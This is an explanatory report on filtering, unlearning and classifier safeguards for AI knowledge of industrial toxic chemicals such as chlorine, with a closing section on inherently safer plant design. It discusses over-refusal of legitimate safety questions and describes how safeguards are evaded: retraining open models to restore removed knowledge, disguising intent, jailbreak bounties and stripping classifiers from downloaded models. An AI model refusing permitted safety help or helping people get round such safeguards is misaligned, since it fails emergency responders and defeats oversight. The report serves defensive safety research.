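The small model scored an F1 of 0.94 out of 1 in testing. F1 combines recall, the share of harmful documents that a filter catches, with precision, the share of flagged documents that are harmful. The score depends heavily on how common harmful documents are in the test, and they are rare in real training text.

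Suppose that a million documents mention chlorine and 100 of them concern its use as a weapon. A filter catches 94% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

weapons documents deleted = 100 × 0.94 = 94

ordinary documents deleted = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

precision = 94 / (94 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99% of the deleted documents are harmless. The filter's F1 score would be about 0.02 on this collection, compared with about 0.96 on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless documents. For half of its deletions to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag at most about one harmless document in 10,600.

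The model would still learn from nearly 990,000 ordinary documents about chlorine. Losing 1% of them would hardly matter if the loss were random, but a filter wrongly flags the documents that most resemble its target. Suppose 5,000 of the million are guides for hospitals and fire crews on deliberate releases, and 3,000 of the filter's mistakes are among them. The filter would delete 60% of those guides but only 0.7% of the other ordinary documents. A broad test of the model's knowledge could easily miss the loss.

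A second check could help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. With the same error rates, it would leave 88 weapons documents and about 100 ordinary ones on the list for deletion. But two classifiers that look for similar features tend to make the same mistakes.

For a target this narrow, a developer could also pay people to read the documents the filter flagged. At two minutes each, one person could read all 10,093 in about eight weeks. A developer could afford this for one chemical but not for every subject of concern, and reviewers would still not see the six weapons documents the filter missed.

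A million documents is a realistic number. Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (*Getting Your Indices in a Row*, 2025) built a searchable index of more than half the training text of Apertus, a Swiss family of open language models. They found 2.96 million English documents containing at least one of 17 chemical terms. The terms included phosgene and hydrogen cyanide but not chlorine. Hydrogen cyanide was among those with exceptionally high counts, and most mentions of such common compounds were unrelated to making weapons.

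Some rarer terms with a much closer connection to weapons also appeared often in non-English documents, which an English-only filter would miss.

### Filters tested on biology and medicine

In 2024 most researchers were still trying to remove knowledge after training. The best-known example is RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP. But unlearned knowledge usually comes back after a little further training, so several groups turned to pretraining instead.

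For the paper *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the research group EleutherAI tried to remove biology that could help someone build a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) on 550 billion tokens of text.

The full filter had two stages. The first searched each document for terms from a list that a language model had drawn up from 24,453 scientific papers. About 92% of documents had too few of these terms to need a closer look, and a small classifier scored the rest. Because the keyword check needed so little computation, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

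The strongest version of the filter skipped the classifier and deleted all the pretraining documents that the keyword list had flagged, or 8.42% of the total. Most of this text was probably harmless, since it is very unlikely that one in twelve documents on the web would help anyone build a biological weapon. Adding the classifier would have spared only some of it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the classifier was set to catch 98% of the target documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were real targets.

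The filtered models performed at about chance when they had to judge each answer separately, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models did better than chance when shown all four answers together, which may partly reflect test-taking tricks. The researchers found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so they also tested the models on questions that other models could not answer from the choices alone.

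This also affects how to read Anthropic's result. If cues in the answers helped its models guess and raised their scores by three points, the true guessing baseline would be 28%, and the same two scores would mean a 51% reduction in knowledge. Nobody has published the correct baseline for those models.

*Deep Ignorance* also tested teaching false information, a strategy related to the 2023 proposal to add errors to chemical data. The researchers had an AI model rewrite thousands of biology papers with mistakes and mixed these versions into the later part of training. This did no better than filtering alone, and further training on the false papers often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models better at recognising plausible answers.

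Deleting a whole document to remove one dangerous paragraph can also discard a lot of useful text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. In one version, they left the medical words in the training text but did not train the model to predict them. In another, they replaced the words with a blank marker.

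Token filtering did less damage to knowledge of biology than document filtering for the same loss of medical knowledge. With token filtering, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better as models grew, which is encouraging because the models companies sell are far larger than any in these experiments.

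Rathi and Radford also asked their models common health questions from the public. The token-filtered models gave correct answers about a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. This was a success because the experiment aimed to remove medical knowledge. But if the filter targeted phosgene and had the same effect, a nurse asking how the gas had affected a patient's lungs would be much less likely to get a correct answer.

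In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*) went further by using some of the deleted text to try to weaken the model's knowledge. They also worked with medicine, in models of up to about a billion parameters. They first deleted the most medical documents, which held 20% of all the tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the most medical part of the deleted text.

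In the paper's results, removing medical knowledge also weakened knowledge of biology, a related subject. Filtering alone made correct answers less probable by 1.27 on its scale for medical questions, 0.44 for biology and 0.03 for general subjects. With reverse training, the losses were 4.09 for medicine, 0.59 for biology and 0.16 for general subjects. Reverse training therefore did less damage to biology than filtering did relative to the loss in medicine, but more in absolute terms.

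Reverse training also makes a filter's mistakes more harmful. If an ordinary filter wrongly flags a guide to chlorine leaks, the model doesn't learn from the guide, but with DETER it could learn to get the guide's contents wrong. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge this risk but did not test how much it matters. They limited the risk by using only the highest-scoring documents, which would be harder with a target as rare as chlorine weapons.

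### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Another approach lets the model learn the dangerous material but confines it to a part that the developer can switch off. Shilov and colleagues call their version selective gradient masking. Before training a model on English Wikipedia, they reserved some of its internal units for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only those units. They switched the reserved units off for articles confidently labelled as something else, so the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved units to zero.

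The labels don't have to be perfect, because once the reserved units have begun to specialise in biology, unlabelled biology articles tend to change those units more than the others. The method removed more biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge, but it slowed general learning by about 6%. The model was tiny by current standards, with 254 million parameters.

One filter in that comparison deleted chemistry, medicine and environmental articles as well as biology ones, to catch biology that had been labeled as something else. This is an extreme case, but a developer who wants to be sure of removing one subject may also lose several useful ones.

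Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer of the model for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for a company's private code. The output of each enlarged layer is:

output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + … + m₄ × module₄(x)

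Here *x* is the layer's input, and each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. With four modules, one trained model can provide 2⁴ = 16 combinations of knowledge. A developer using filtering would have to train five separate models to get the five combinations in the main experiment.

In models of up to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training text. When half the training text had no labels, GRAM removed more knowledge than filtering did. Roland and colleagues found that the GRAM model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an unfiltered model that was 60% of the way through its training, while the filtered model did as well as one that was 85% of the way through.

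Much of the 60% probably reflects ordinary language ability rather than remaining knowledge, since a model can predict most of the words in a virology paper without knowing any virology. The measure is useful for comparing methods, but it does not show whether a model could help someone with a dangerous task.

With this design, a developer could switch on a phosgene module for a chemical company's engineers and leave it off for the public. But someone would have to decide what belongs in the module. If it held everything about phosgene, a nurse using the public version would lose the medical facts, and if it held only weaponisation knowledge, the engineers would have no use for it. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible when the unwanted knowledge overlaps substantially with knowledge that users need.

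### How easily the knowledge comes back

Because people can retrain open models, researchers measure how much text on the removed subject a model must be trained on to regain the knowledge. The table gives the number of training tokens a model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The biology figures come from Shilov and colleagues. The medicine figures come from Glarou and Jaggi, who applied RMU to a model that had already been filtered.

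| Method | Biology, 254 million parameters | Medicine, about 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering | 85–92 million | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | Not tested | 0.23 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million | Not tested |
| DETER | Not tested | 2.09 million |

The results can be compared within each column. Gradient masking lasted seven times as long as RMU, but hardly longer than filtering. DETER lasted 20 times as long as filtering alone, and its advantage grew with model size. But even DETER's 2.09 million tokens were only about 0.01% of the number used to pretrain the model.

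The two columns can't be compared, because the experiments used different training text and different tests. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* remained substantially resistant through about 300 million tokens of further training, far more than any figure in the table, so no single number describes how durable filtering is.

Computing costs are a weak barrier. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) estimates that someone who already had suitable text could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that finding the text would be harder. It notes that the WMDP questions and their accompanying collections cost more than $200,000 to produce, although those contain only stand-ins for dangerous material.

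For industrial chemicals, the difficulty of finding text to retrain a model depends on what the filter removed. A company could restore ordinary knowledge about chlorine to an over-filtered open model by training it on safety sheets and engineering manuals, which are easy to collect. Tested instructions for an attack are much rarer. A filter that removed only such instructions might therefore be harder to undo than a broad one, but none of these experiments compared the two.

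### Filtering in released models

Most leading AI companies also do some basic filtering of the training text for their own models as part of their safety work, according to Rathi and Radford. But *Deep Ignorance* noted in 2025 that none of the companies that had mentioned filtering out harmful content gave precise details of what they deleted, how much, or how they checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much useful text was also deleted.

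Developers of biology models have been more specific. Maiwald and colleagues name two released models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, whose developers left certain viral genomes or proteins out of the training data. These models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Sequences are easier to sort because scientific databases already record which organism each one comes from, while no similar database labels sentences about chlorine by their purpose.

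Maiwald and colleagues trained similar protein models, the largest with 3 billion parameters, to see how well this works. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and had almost no effect on their predictions for other proteins. Further training on the missing sequences restored the lost ability for about $80 of computing time. The experiment is good evidence that filtering can be selective when the categories are clear, and that further training can reverse its effect.

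### When a model can look things up

Filtered models can still understand and use information they are given. *Deep Ignorance* showed this with 1,000 biology questions asked in two ways. In the closed-book version, the model had to rely on what it had learned. In the open-book version, it also received the summary of a scientific paper containing the answer. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well on the open-book questions.

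The experiment supplied the right passage, so it did not test whether a model could find one. Current AI agents can search the web. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, notes that online search can give a model abilities that its developer kept out of its training.

Search undoes most of what a filter achieves against an attacker who wants basic facts about chlorine. *Deep Ignorance* argues that a model that can search gives limited extra help to a person who can search for the same information. That argument is reasonable for a single fact but less convincing for a long task, in which an agent could read hundreds of pages, compare them and explain the result to a novice.

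The researchers found a partial defence in circuit breaking, a form of further training that disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes harmful material. Models with this training did badly on the biology questions even when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking worked well alongside filtering, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the passage.

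Circuit breaking would be a poor choice for industrial chemicals. A fire officer might paste a safety data sheet into a chatbot and ask which protective equipment the crew needs. A model trained to fail on passages about toxic gases would also fail on the officer's question, possibly without warning.

Because a filtered model can still use text it is given, filtering does less harm to legitimate users. If a filter has deleted too many emergency guides, the developer can connect the model to the current *Emergency Response Guidebook*. For more sensitive material, *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a company let only trusted users connect its model to a restricted database. This restriction works only while the company controls access to the model.

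However, supplied documents cannot replace all the removed knowledge, because the officer has to know there is something to look up. Search is much better at restoring facts on request than at restoring the background knowledge that prompts a warning.

### What the results imply for industrial chemicals

No published experiment appears to have removed a model's knowledge of chlorine, phosgene or hydrogen cyanide and then tested what help plant operators, fire crews or physicians would lose. Chen and colleagues came closest, but they combined chemical weapons with other kinds of weapons and tested ordinary chemistry only with general exam questions.

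A developer could probably remove a model's knowledge of industrial chemistry as a whole, since filtering has had a similar effect on models' knowledge of medicine and biology. Doing so would be useless in practice, because far more people need the subject than would misuse it.

Removing only the weaponisation knowledge would depend on separability, the degree to which harmful knowledge can be removed without losing knowledge that legitimate users need. Medicine and biology are separate academic fields, yet filtering out medicine weakened a model about a third as much in biology as in medicine itself. How a chlorine cloud spreads after an attack and how it spreads after an accident are nearly the same topic, so a filter that tries to remove one and keep the other should have worse side effects unless it is extremely precise.

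Token filtering is the most promising of these methods for that job because it could delete a few sentences of instructions from a long history of chemical warfare and keep the rest. But it needs a classifier that can distinguish instructions from warnings, even when both contain the word "phosgene". Rathi and Radford's classifier only had to recognise medical language.

Researchers could settle much of this by training two otherwise identical models, one of them without the passages on using these gases as weapons. They would test both on questions from hazmat exams, operator training and hospital toxicology, first without search and then with it. Before training the models, they could count how many such passages exist. The count would take relatively little computing power, since Altemir Mariñas and colleagues indexed trillions of tokens with less than 0.1% of the computing power that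 went into training Apertus. If there were a few hundred passages, people could check each one by hand.

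## Judging requests instead of removing knowledge

A developer who leaves knowledge of chlorine in a model can still control how the model uses it. The argument for this approach is that the knowledge does no harm until someone uses it to hurt people, so the developer should judge what each person asks for and why. This resembles the treaty's general purpose criterion, except that a chatbot may have only a few lines of text to judge a person's purpose by.

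### Three questions about chlorine

A chatbot might receive any of these questions:

- "I train staff at a waterworks. What should they do in a leak drill when the chlorine alarm sounds?"
- "My indoor pool smells strongly of chlorine. Is it safe to swim?"
- "I'm writing a history essay. Why didn't the chlorine attack at Ypres win the battle for Germany?"

The model can't check the trainer's stated job or purpose. This hardly matters, because someone who lied about them would learn only how to escape from the gas. A good answer tells staff to get out, stay upwind, account for everyone and leave the leak to people with breathing equipment.

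Like most people, the pool owner gives no reason for asking. The smell usually comes from chloramines, which form when chlorine reacts with sweat and urine, so the owner should test the water and air the room. If a model required a reason before answering, it would annoy many pool owners without protecting anyone.

The essay question contains the most alarming words, but its answer, that Germany had too few reserves ready, is in any history of the battle. If the same user then asked how to repeat the attack today, that request would be much better evidence of their intent than the claim about an essay, whether or not the essay exists.

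A simple rule explains why the model can answer all three without knowing whether the person is honest. Let *p* be the probability that someone who sends this request wants to cause harm, *B* the benefit of the answer to an honest user, and *H* the extra harm if an attacker receives it. Answering does more good than harm when:

(1 − p) × B > p × H

For the leak drill, *H* is about zero, so *p* makes no difference. If an answer would do 10,000 times as much harm when given to an attacker as good when given to anyone else, the model should give it only when fewer than about one in 10,000 of the people asking are attackers. What users say about themselves affects *p*, but the model usually can't verify it. *B* and *H* depend mostly on what the answer would contain, which the model can examine directly.

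### How models handle ambiguous chemistry

DualChem, a test from the data company Scale AI, measures how models respond to chemistry questions that could serve either honest research or an attack. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions written by chemistry experts, most of whom have advanced degrees. US government specialists advised on the scope. The questions resemble ones that chemists ask and avoid openly hostile wording.

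Scale AI tested more than 30 models, which answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average. The best scored about 67%. With help from a model, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry raised their scores from about 32% to about 48%. This large gain only brought them to roughly the level of an average model working alone, so they may have added little to the answers they received.

Models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use and gave a substantive answer anyway. Sehwag found only a weak connection between identifying a risk and refusing. This may not be a failure, because the questions also have honest uses, and a model that refused every question it recognised as sensitive would also refuse graduate students. The models' severity ratings agreed only weakly with those of human experts, which is more worrying because a model that can't distinguish a mildly sensitive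 question from a serious one will estimate *H* badly.

DualChem covers laboratory work such as designing, making and purifying molecules, so the gain of 16 percentage points is poor evidence of how much a model would help someone with a stolen cylinder of chlorine.

### Separating the action from the chemical

*ChemGuard-MS* (Shao, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reports a similar gap between recognising a risk and acting on it. The researchers asked 22 models about 100 compounds that official and scientific records associate with some risk. In one conversation they asked the model to identify a compound, and in a separate one they asked for help making or obtaining it.

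The models mentioned a compound's legal status in 64.9% of their identification answers. They gave substantive help in 73.2% of the cases where they had mentioned it and 77.8% of those where they hadn't. That gap is well within the margin of error, so awareness of the law made no detectable difference. The models did refuse more often for these compounds (22.1%) than for 200 comparison compounds (6.1%). One model helped about a tenth of the time, while several nearly always did.

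ChemGuard-MS, the system that Shao and colleagues built in response, assesses the compound and the requested action separately, then combines the results. It checks the compound against official lists and compares its structure and predicted effects with those of known substances. A small language model classifies the requested action as describing the compound, protecting people from it, making or processing it, or acquiring it.

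| Evidence about the compound | Describe or protect | Make or acquire |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky | Allow | Block |
| Incomplete | Allow | Hold for review |
| Complete, with no flag | Allow | Allow |

In the main test, the system blocked 93.9% of requests to make or acquire risky compounds and held the other 6.1% for review, so none went through automatically. It allowed 98.3% of requests for description or protection, including every protective one. Nearly all its mistakes on harmless requests came from two wordings about paperwork and text editing that mentioned an operation. It restricted requests to make or acquire comparison compounds more often, blocking about 4% and holding another 21%.

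These error rates are probably optimistic. The test used 31,488 combinations of a request and a compound, but the requests had only 64 wordings, which the researchers had already examined during development. Real users would phrase requests in many more ways. The researchers also simulated the laboratory tools that the system is meant to control.

Judging the action separately from the compound suits chemicals that nobody can ban by name. A rule based only on the word "chlorine" can either block a trainer's question about a leak drill or allow an attacker's request for help. A classifier that considers the action can leave hazard information available for every chemical and learn to ignore alarming names. In one experiment, inserting a compound's name into a request changed 11.4% of an ordinary model's classifications, but only 0.06% after training for the task.

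ChemGuard-MS would not work for industrial chemicals without changes. Medicines and psychoactive drugs make up 88.5% of its compounds, and its predictions of biological activity mostly concern effects on the nervous system, whereas chlorine injures the lungs. Adding chlorine to the list of risky compounds would not solve the problem, because the system would then block a waterworks' routine orders along with an attacker's.

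A waterworks and an attacker may both want to buy and store chlorine, but only the attacker wants to expose people to it. ChemGuard-MS has no separate category for exposing people to a chemical. A version for industrial chemicals would need one, and should block requests in that category, whatever the chemical. This would bring the system closer to the general purpose criterion.

### What published classifier rules allow

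Developers can teach a safeguard classifier similar distinctions through written rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic researchers list permitted and restricted topics in plain language, use a model to write many examples of each, and train classifiers on the examples. One classifier checks what the user sends. Another scores the answer as the main model produces it and stops it if the score gets too high.

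The paper's example rules for chemical weapons restrict conversations about acquiring, producing, formulating or weaponising any Schedule 1 chemical, and about evading controls on chemicals in Schedules 1 and 2. They permit conversations about water purification, common industrial processes, the safe handling of everyday chemicals and laboratory safety. The leak drill and the pool question are clearly permitted.

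The history essay probably does too, since the rules allow "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons". *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a classifier that anyone can download, is clearer because its example rules list chemical-weapons history and OPCW treaties as harmless subjects.

The restrictions in Anthropic's example don't name Schedule 3 chemicals such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, or unlisted ones such as chlorine. The example also leaves attacks on critical infrastructure to other safeguards. A company's working rules may be broader than an example in a research paper. But rules tied to the schedules define chemical weapons by a list, a mistake the treaty's drafters avoided. A better rule would restrict help with deliberately exposing people to any toxic chemical and explicitly permit help with preventing, detecting and treating exposure.

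Anthropic invited 405 people to try to defeat an early version of the classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked across ten forbidden questions. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. That version also refused far more harmless requests than later ones did. In automated tests of a later version, the model refused more than 95% of attempts to get round its safeguards, compared with 14% without the classifiers.

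However, this protection is strongest for long and complicated projects. In a simplified model, Sharma and colleagues assume that an attacker must complete every step of a process. With an unprotected AI model, each step succeeds 95% of the time. With classifiers, the attacker gets full detail for 60% of the steps and partial detail for the rest, and a step with partial detail succeeds half the time. The average chance of success per step is then:

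0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

For a process with *n* steps, the classifiers multiply the overall chance of success by (0.77 / 0.95)ⁿ. With 50 steps, they reduce it by a factor of about 36,000, though the paper's own simulation gives a median of about 100,000. With three steps, they reduce it by less than half. The classifiers would therefore hinder someone making a nerve agent much more than someone who had stolen chlorine.

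### How safety frameworks treat chemical risk

AI companies' safety frameworks also concentrate on attackers who make their weapons. Anthropic sets joint thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. The company judged, with some uncertainty, that its Claude Mythos 5.1 model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) revised the CB-2 threshold in August but still covered chemical and biological weapons together.

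Neither threshold fits ready-made chlorine well, since a model could in principle fall below CB-1 and still help someone misuse an industrial chemical.

Within these joint categories, biology has received more attention than chemistry. Anthropic says its early evaluations and safeguards focused largely on biological weapons because of the potential consequences. The *Beam Model Technical Report* also covers biological weapons more fully, drawing on tests of knowledge, performance as an agent, refusals and help to human users. For chemical weapons, it relies on the multiple-choice questions in WMDP-Chem and cautions that a higher score does not by itself show that a model can develop or use such weapons.

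This priority is reasonable if the aim is to prevent the largest disasters, because a disease can spread from person to person, while a chemical release is limited by the amount that escapes. *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, accepts that difference but argues for assessing chemical risk separately. This would make particular sense for industrial chemicals, because the usual tests check whether a model can help someone make a weapon, which misses the most likely form of help.

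### Safety questions that get refused

Judging requests preserves a model's knowledge, but when the model refuses a nurse's question, it helps her no more than if a filter had deleted the answer. She at least knows that she has no answer and can call a poison centre.

Companies acknowledge such mistakes. In *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, Anthropic tells users that the filters may sometimes block legitimate messages, although they are not meant to block general science, education or commonly available information. The tests in *Forbidden Science* (2025) were partly a response to an Anthropic restriction on discussing chemical methods for recycling plastic.

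When Sharma and colleagues tested Anthropic's classifiers on ordinary traffic, the share of refused requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points. But an average over all traffic can hide a serious problem in one subject. If one conversation in 1,000 concerned hazardous chemicals and the classifiers refused all of them, the overall rate would rise by just 0.1 points. The small overall increase therefore doesn't rule out very poor service for plant operators and fire crews.

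Alarming words cause many of the mistakes. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studied probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Existing probes often reacted to a few words, even when their training data included many harmless technical conversations. The researchers' alternative averages the scores of the *K* most suspicious stretches of text, so several must look suspicious before the probe flags the text.

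In a simplified example with *K* set to eight, one stretch of a first-aid answer scores 0.99 because it contains the word "phosgene", and the next seven score 0.05 each. A probe that uses only the highest score would stop the answer. The average of all eight scores is (0.99 + 7 × 0.05) / 8 ≈ 0.17, which is probably low enough to let the answer through. With false alarms fixed at 1% of harmless conversations, the new method caught about 36% more of the harmful ones than earlier probes. It also improved results on chemical weapons for all three model families tested.

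Anthropic's experience with biology shows how much developers can improve safeguards by rewriting their rules. The company released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with deliberately cautious safeguards, which triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). At first they blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related interventions fell by about 85% in August, after the company described harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier.

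When these safeguards trigger, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic still handled toxicology this way after the August update. This is a good compromise for most questions about chlorine or phosgene, because the symptoms and first aid are common knowledge that a weaker model should also have. A nurse therefore loses little, though a pharmaceutical chemist with a difficult research problem loses more.

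A model can also answer a safety question wrongly. *ChemSafetyBench* (2024) gives the example of a model that assures someone that a poisonous pesticide is safe. Models' mediocre results on hazardous-materials exams suggest that this worry was justified at the time. Shao and colleagues also found that some models confuse danger with legal status. They asked eight models whether four chemicals were officially listed ingredients for controlled substances. The models called them precursors in 44 of 64 answers, but only seven answers cited a suitable legal basis, and some cited toxicity or corrosiveness instead. A model that confuses the two might treat chlorine as forbidden merely because it is poisonous.

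Existing safeguard classifiers also make this distinction poorly. Shao and colleagues reworded requests about risky and comparison compounds and tested three classifiers on them. Two let through at least 90% of each kind. The third blocked more requests, but it blocked 34% of those about comparison compounds and only 26% of those about risky ones.

No one seems to have published a measurement of how often current models refuse safety questions about chlorine, phosgene or hydrogen cyanide. A developer could measure this with fairly little effort by collecting questions from operator training, hazmat courses and poison centres and counting the refusals and errors. *SciHazard* (2026) states that automated graders often lack expertise and rely on superficial cues, which is a reason to have specialists check the results.

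### Disguised intent

One objection to judging requests is that attackers lie. Anthropic warns that sophisticated users know how to make dangerous biology look like ordinary research. In McPhillips's CNN report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, the company describes five cases in which users evaded regional restrictions and tried to hide the purpose of their work. Anthropic caught these users, but nobody knows how many others it missed.

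Safeguards have also failed to stop people who were not trying very hard. *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from the models despite the safeguards.

The objection is right about what users claim. A claim should change a model's estimate only if honest people make it more or less often than attackers do:

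odds of harmful intent after the claim = odds before × (share of attackers who make the claim / share of honest users who make it)

If half of honest users mention a job and half of attackers invent one, the likelihood ratio is 1, and mentioning a job doesn't help distinguish the two groups. If attackers are more likely than honest users to offer a reassuring story, the story should slightly raise the model's estimate that the user is an attacker.

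Someone can lie about why they want instructions for exposing people to a gas, but the answer still has to contain those instructions, so a classifier that reads the answer can stop it. This works less well when someone collects harmless-looking pieces of information and assembles them later. A company can look for patterns across an account's conversations, but for chlorine many of the pieces are ordinary safety facts, and blocking those would hurt emergency responders more than attackers.

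A company can ask the small number of people who need more sensitive help for proof instead of accepting their claims. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model offered in two forms. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos. A national laboratory that models chemical attacks could reasonably go through a similar process. A volunteer firefighter at a leak can't wait for approval, so hazard information has to be available without it.

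### Models that run without a screen

Judging requests works least well for downloaded models, because users can leave out the classifier and weaken the refusals with further training. An open classifier such as HaloGuard helps a hospital screen its own chatbot, but an attacker has no reason to install it. Pretraining filtering has an advantage for these models, although there is little about chlorine for it to remove.

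Some screening can still take place outside the model. Shao and colleagues designed ChemGuard-MS to sit between an AI model and the tools it controls, such as automated laboratory equipment, so the equipment's owner can enforce the rules whichever model sends the instructions. A chemical supplier could screen orders in the same way and ask for evidence that a chatbot rarely has, such as a delivery address, a business licence or a purchase history. The supplier can refuse a stranger's order for a cylinder of chlorine whether a person or an AI agent placed it.

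## Inherently safer technology as an alternative to controlling knowledge

Inherently safer technology means designs that remove or reduce a hazard instead of guarding it. Screening orders can keep a stranger from buying a cylinder of chlorine, but a waterworks that no longer uses the gas has no cylinder to steal or break open. Because this approach changes the chemical stock rather than what people know, it works equally well whether an attacker learned chemistry from a textbook, at work or from an AI model.

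### Four ways to shrink a hazard

The idea goes back to Trevor Kletz, a chemist who advised the British company ICI on safety. In June 1974, an explosion killed 28 people at a plant in Flixborough, England, that made an ingredient of nylon. Many engineers looked for better ways to control large stocks of dangerous material afterwards. In a 1977 lecture called "What you don't have, can't leak", Kletz asked why companies needed such large stocks at all.

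Engineers now sort inherently safer designs into four strategies:

| Strategy | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise | Keep less of the dangerous chemical | A factory makes chlorine as it needs it and stores none |
| Substitute | Use a less dangerous chemical or method | A waterworks replaces chlorine gas with bleach |
| Moderate | Use the chemical in a less dangerous form or under milder conditions | A power plant buys ammonia dissolved in water instead of as a pressurised gas |
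| Simplify | Remove equipment and steps that can go wrong | A plant takes out pipes and valves it no longer needs |

The EPA distinguishes these strategies from three other kinds of protection. Passive measures, such as dikes and blast walls, work without power or human action. Active measures, such as alarms and gas detectors, depend on equipment responding. Procedural measures are rules for staff, such as a limit on how full a tank may be. All three leave the chemical where it is, as do fences and guards. If they fail, the tank's whole contents can escape, whereas a plant that has halved its stock can release only half as much.

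### Waterworks that gave up chlorine gas

The wastewater plant in Wilmington, Delaware, switched from chlorine gas to bleach for $160,000. Joe Biden, then a senator for the state, said at a June 2006 hearing that the switch had eliminated a threat to 560,000 people. That works out at about 29 cents per person. He added that the plant had saved money on guards and fences, though he had not calculated how much. His remarks are recorded in the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Inherently Safer Technology in the Context of Chemical Site Security* (2009).

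The hearing also covered a survey by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, of about 1,800 facilities that had left the EPA's Risk Management Program. Of these, 284 had switched to less hazardous chemicals or processes since 1999, reducing the threat to 38 million people. Water facilities made up 207 of the 284. About 87% of the facilities that switched had spent less than $1 million, half had spent less than $100,000, and 34% expected to save money or become more profitable.

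These costs are probably a poor guide to what other facilities would pay, because those that switched voluntarily were likely the ones that could do so cheaply. Only about a tenth of them were among the most dangerous in the country. Biden estimated that 300 high-risk chemical facilities could switch for $300 million, at a "top-end estimate" of $1 million each, but 13% of the facilities in the survey had spent at least $1 million.

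By 2010 the Center for American Progress had identified 554 converted water plants, and put the number of people they no longer endangered at more than 40 million. It reported that at least 2,600 others still used large amounts of chlorine gas, which means about 18% had converted on those figures. The rise from 207 may partly reflect a more thorough search, so it does not measure how fast plants were switching. There appears to be no later national count.

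The 40 million people lived within reach of a worst-case release, and a real leak would harm far fewer. Some of them also live near other plants. Earthjustice's *Comments of Utah Physicians for a Healthy Environment* (2026) puts more than 177 million Americans in the worst-case zone of at least one facility. That figure comes from a 2016 EPA analysis, so it can't show whether the total has fallen since. The number of facilities in the EPA's program fell from 12,396 in 2014 to 11,510 in 2023, but some of those that left may simply have closed.

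Water utilities use very little of the country's chlorine, but they use it close to people. In 2008 the Center for American Progress found that 15 of the 101 most hazardous US chemical facilities were water utilities, and that they endangered about 17 million people. At least 160 large cities already used bleach instead. Replacing a small share of the country's chlorine could therefore remove a much larger share of the danger to the public.

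Ultraviolet light is another substitute, but it leaves nothing in the water to kill germs that enter later, so it suits wastewater plants better than drinking-water systems, which usually need some form of chlorine in their pipes. Chemical Facility Security News' *Water Works and Chlorine Politics* (2008) quotes the American Water Works Association, which represents the water industry, replying to its critics that "no single disinfectant is right for all systems".

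### Making a chemical only as it is consumed

A factory that cannot replace a toxic chemical can often keep less of it. The Center for American Progress lists bleach manufacturers, titanium dioxide producers and makers of the fibres in bulletproof vests that have eliminated bulk chlorine by generating the gas on site as they need it. Phosgene producers already make the gas where they use it, so they only have to decide how much to store between production and use.

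After the methyl isocyanate leak at Bhopal, the American company DuPont developed a process that made the chemical and consumed it almost immediately, so its pesticide plant in La Porte, Texas, no longer needed to keep a large stock. But a design that is inherently safer for one chemical may do nothing about another. In 2014, a leak of a different toxic gas at the same site killed four workers.

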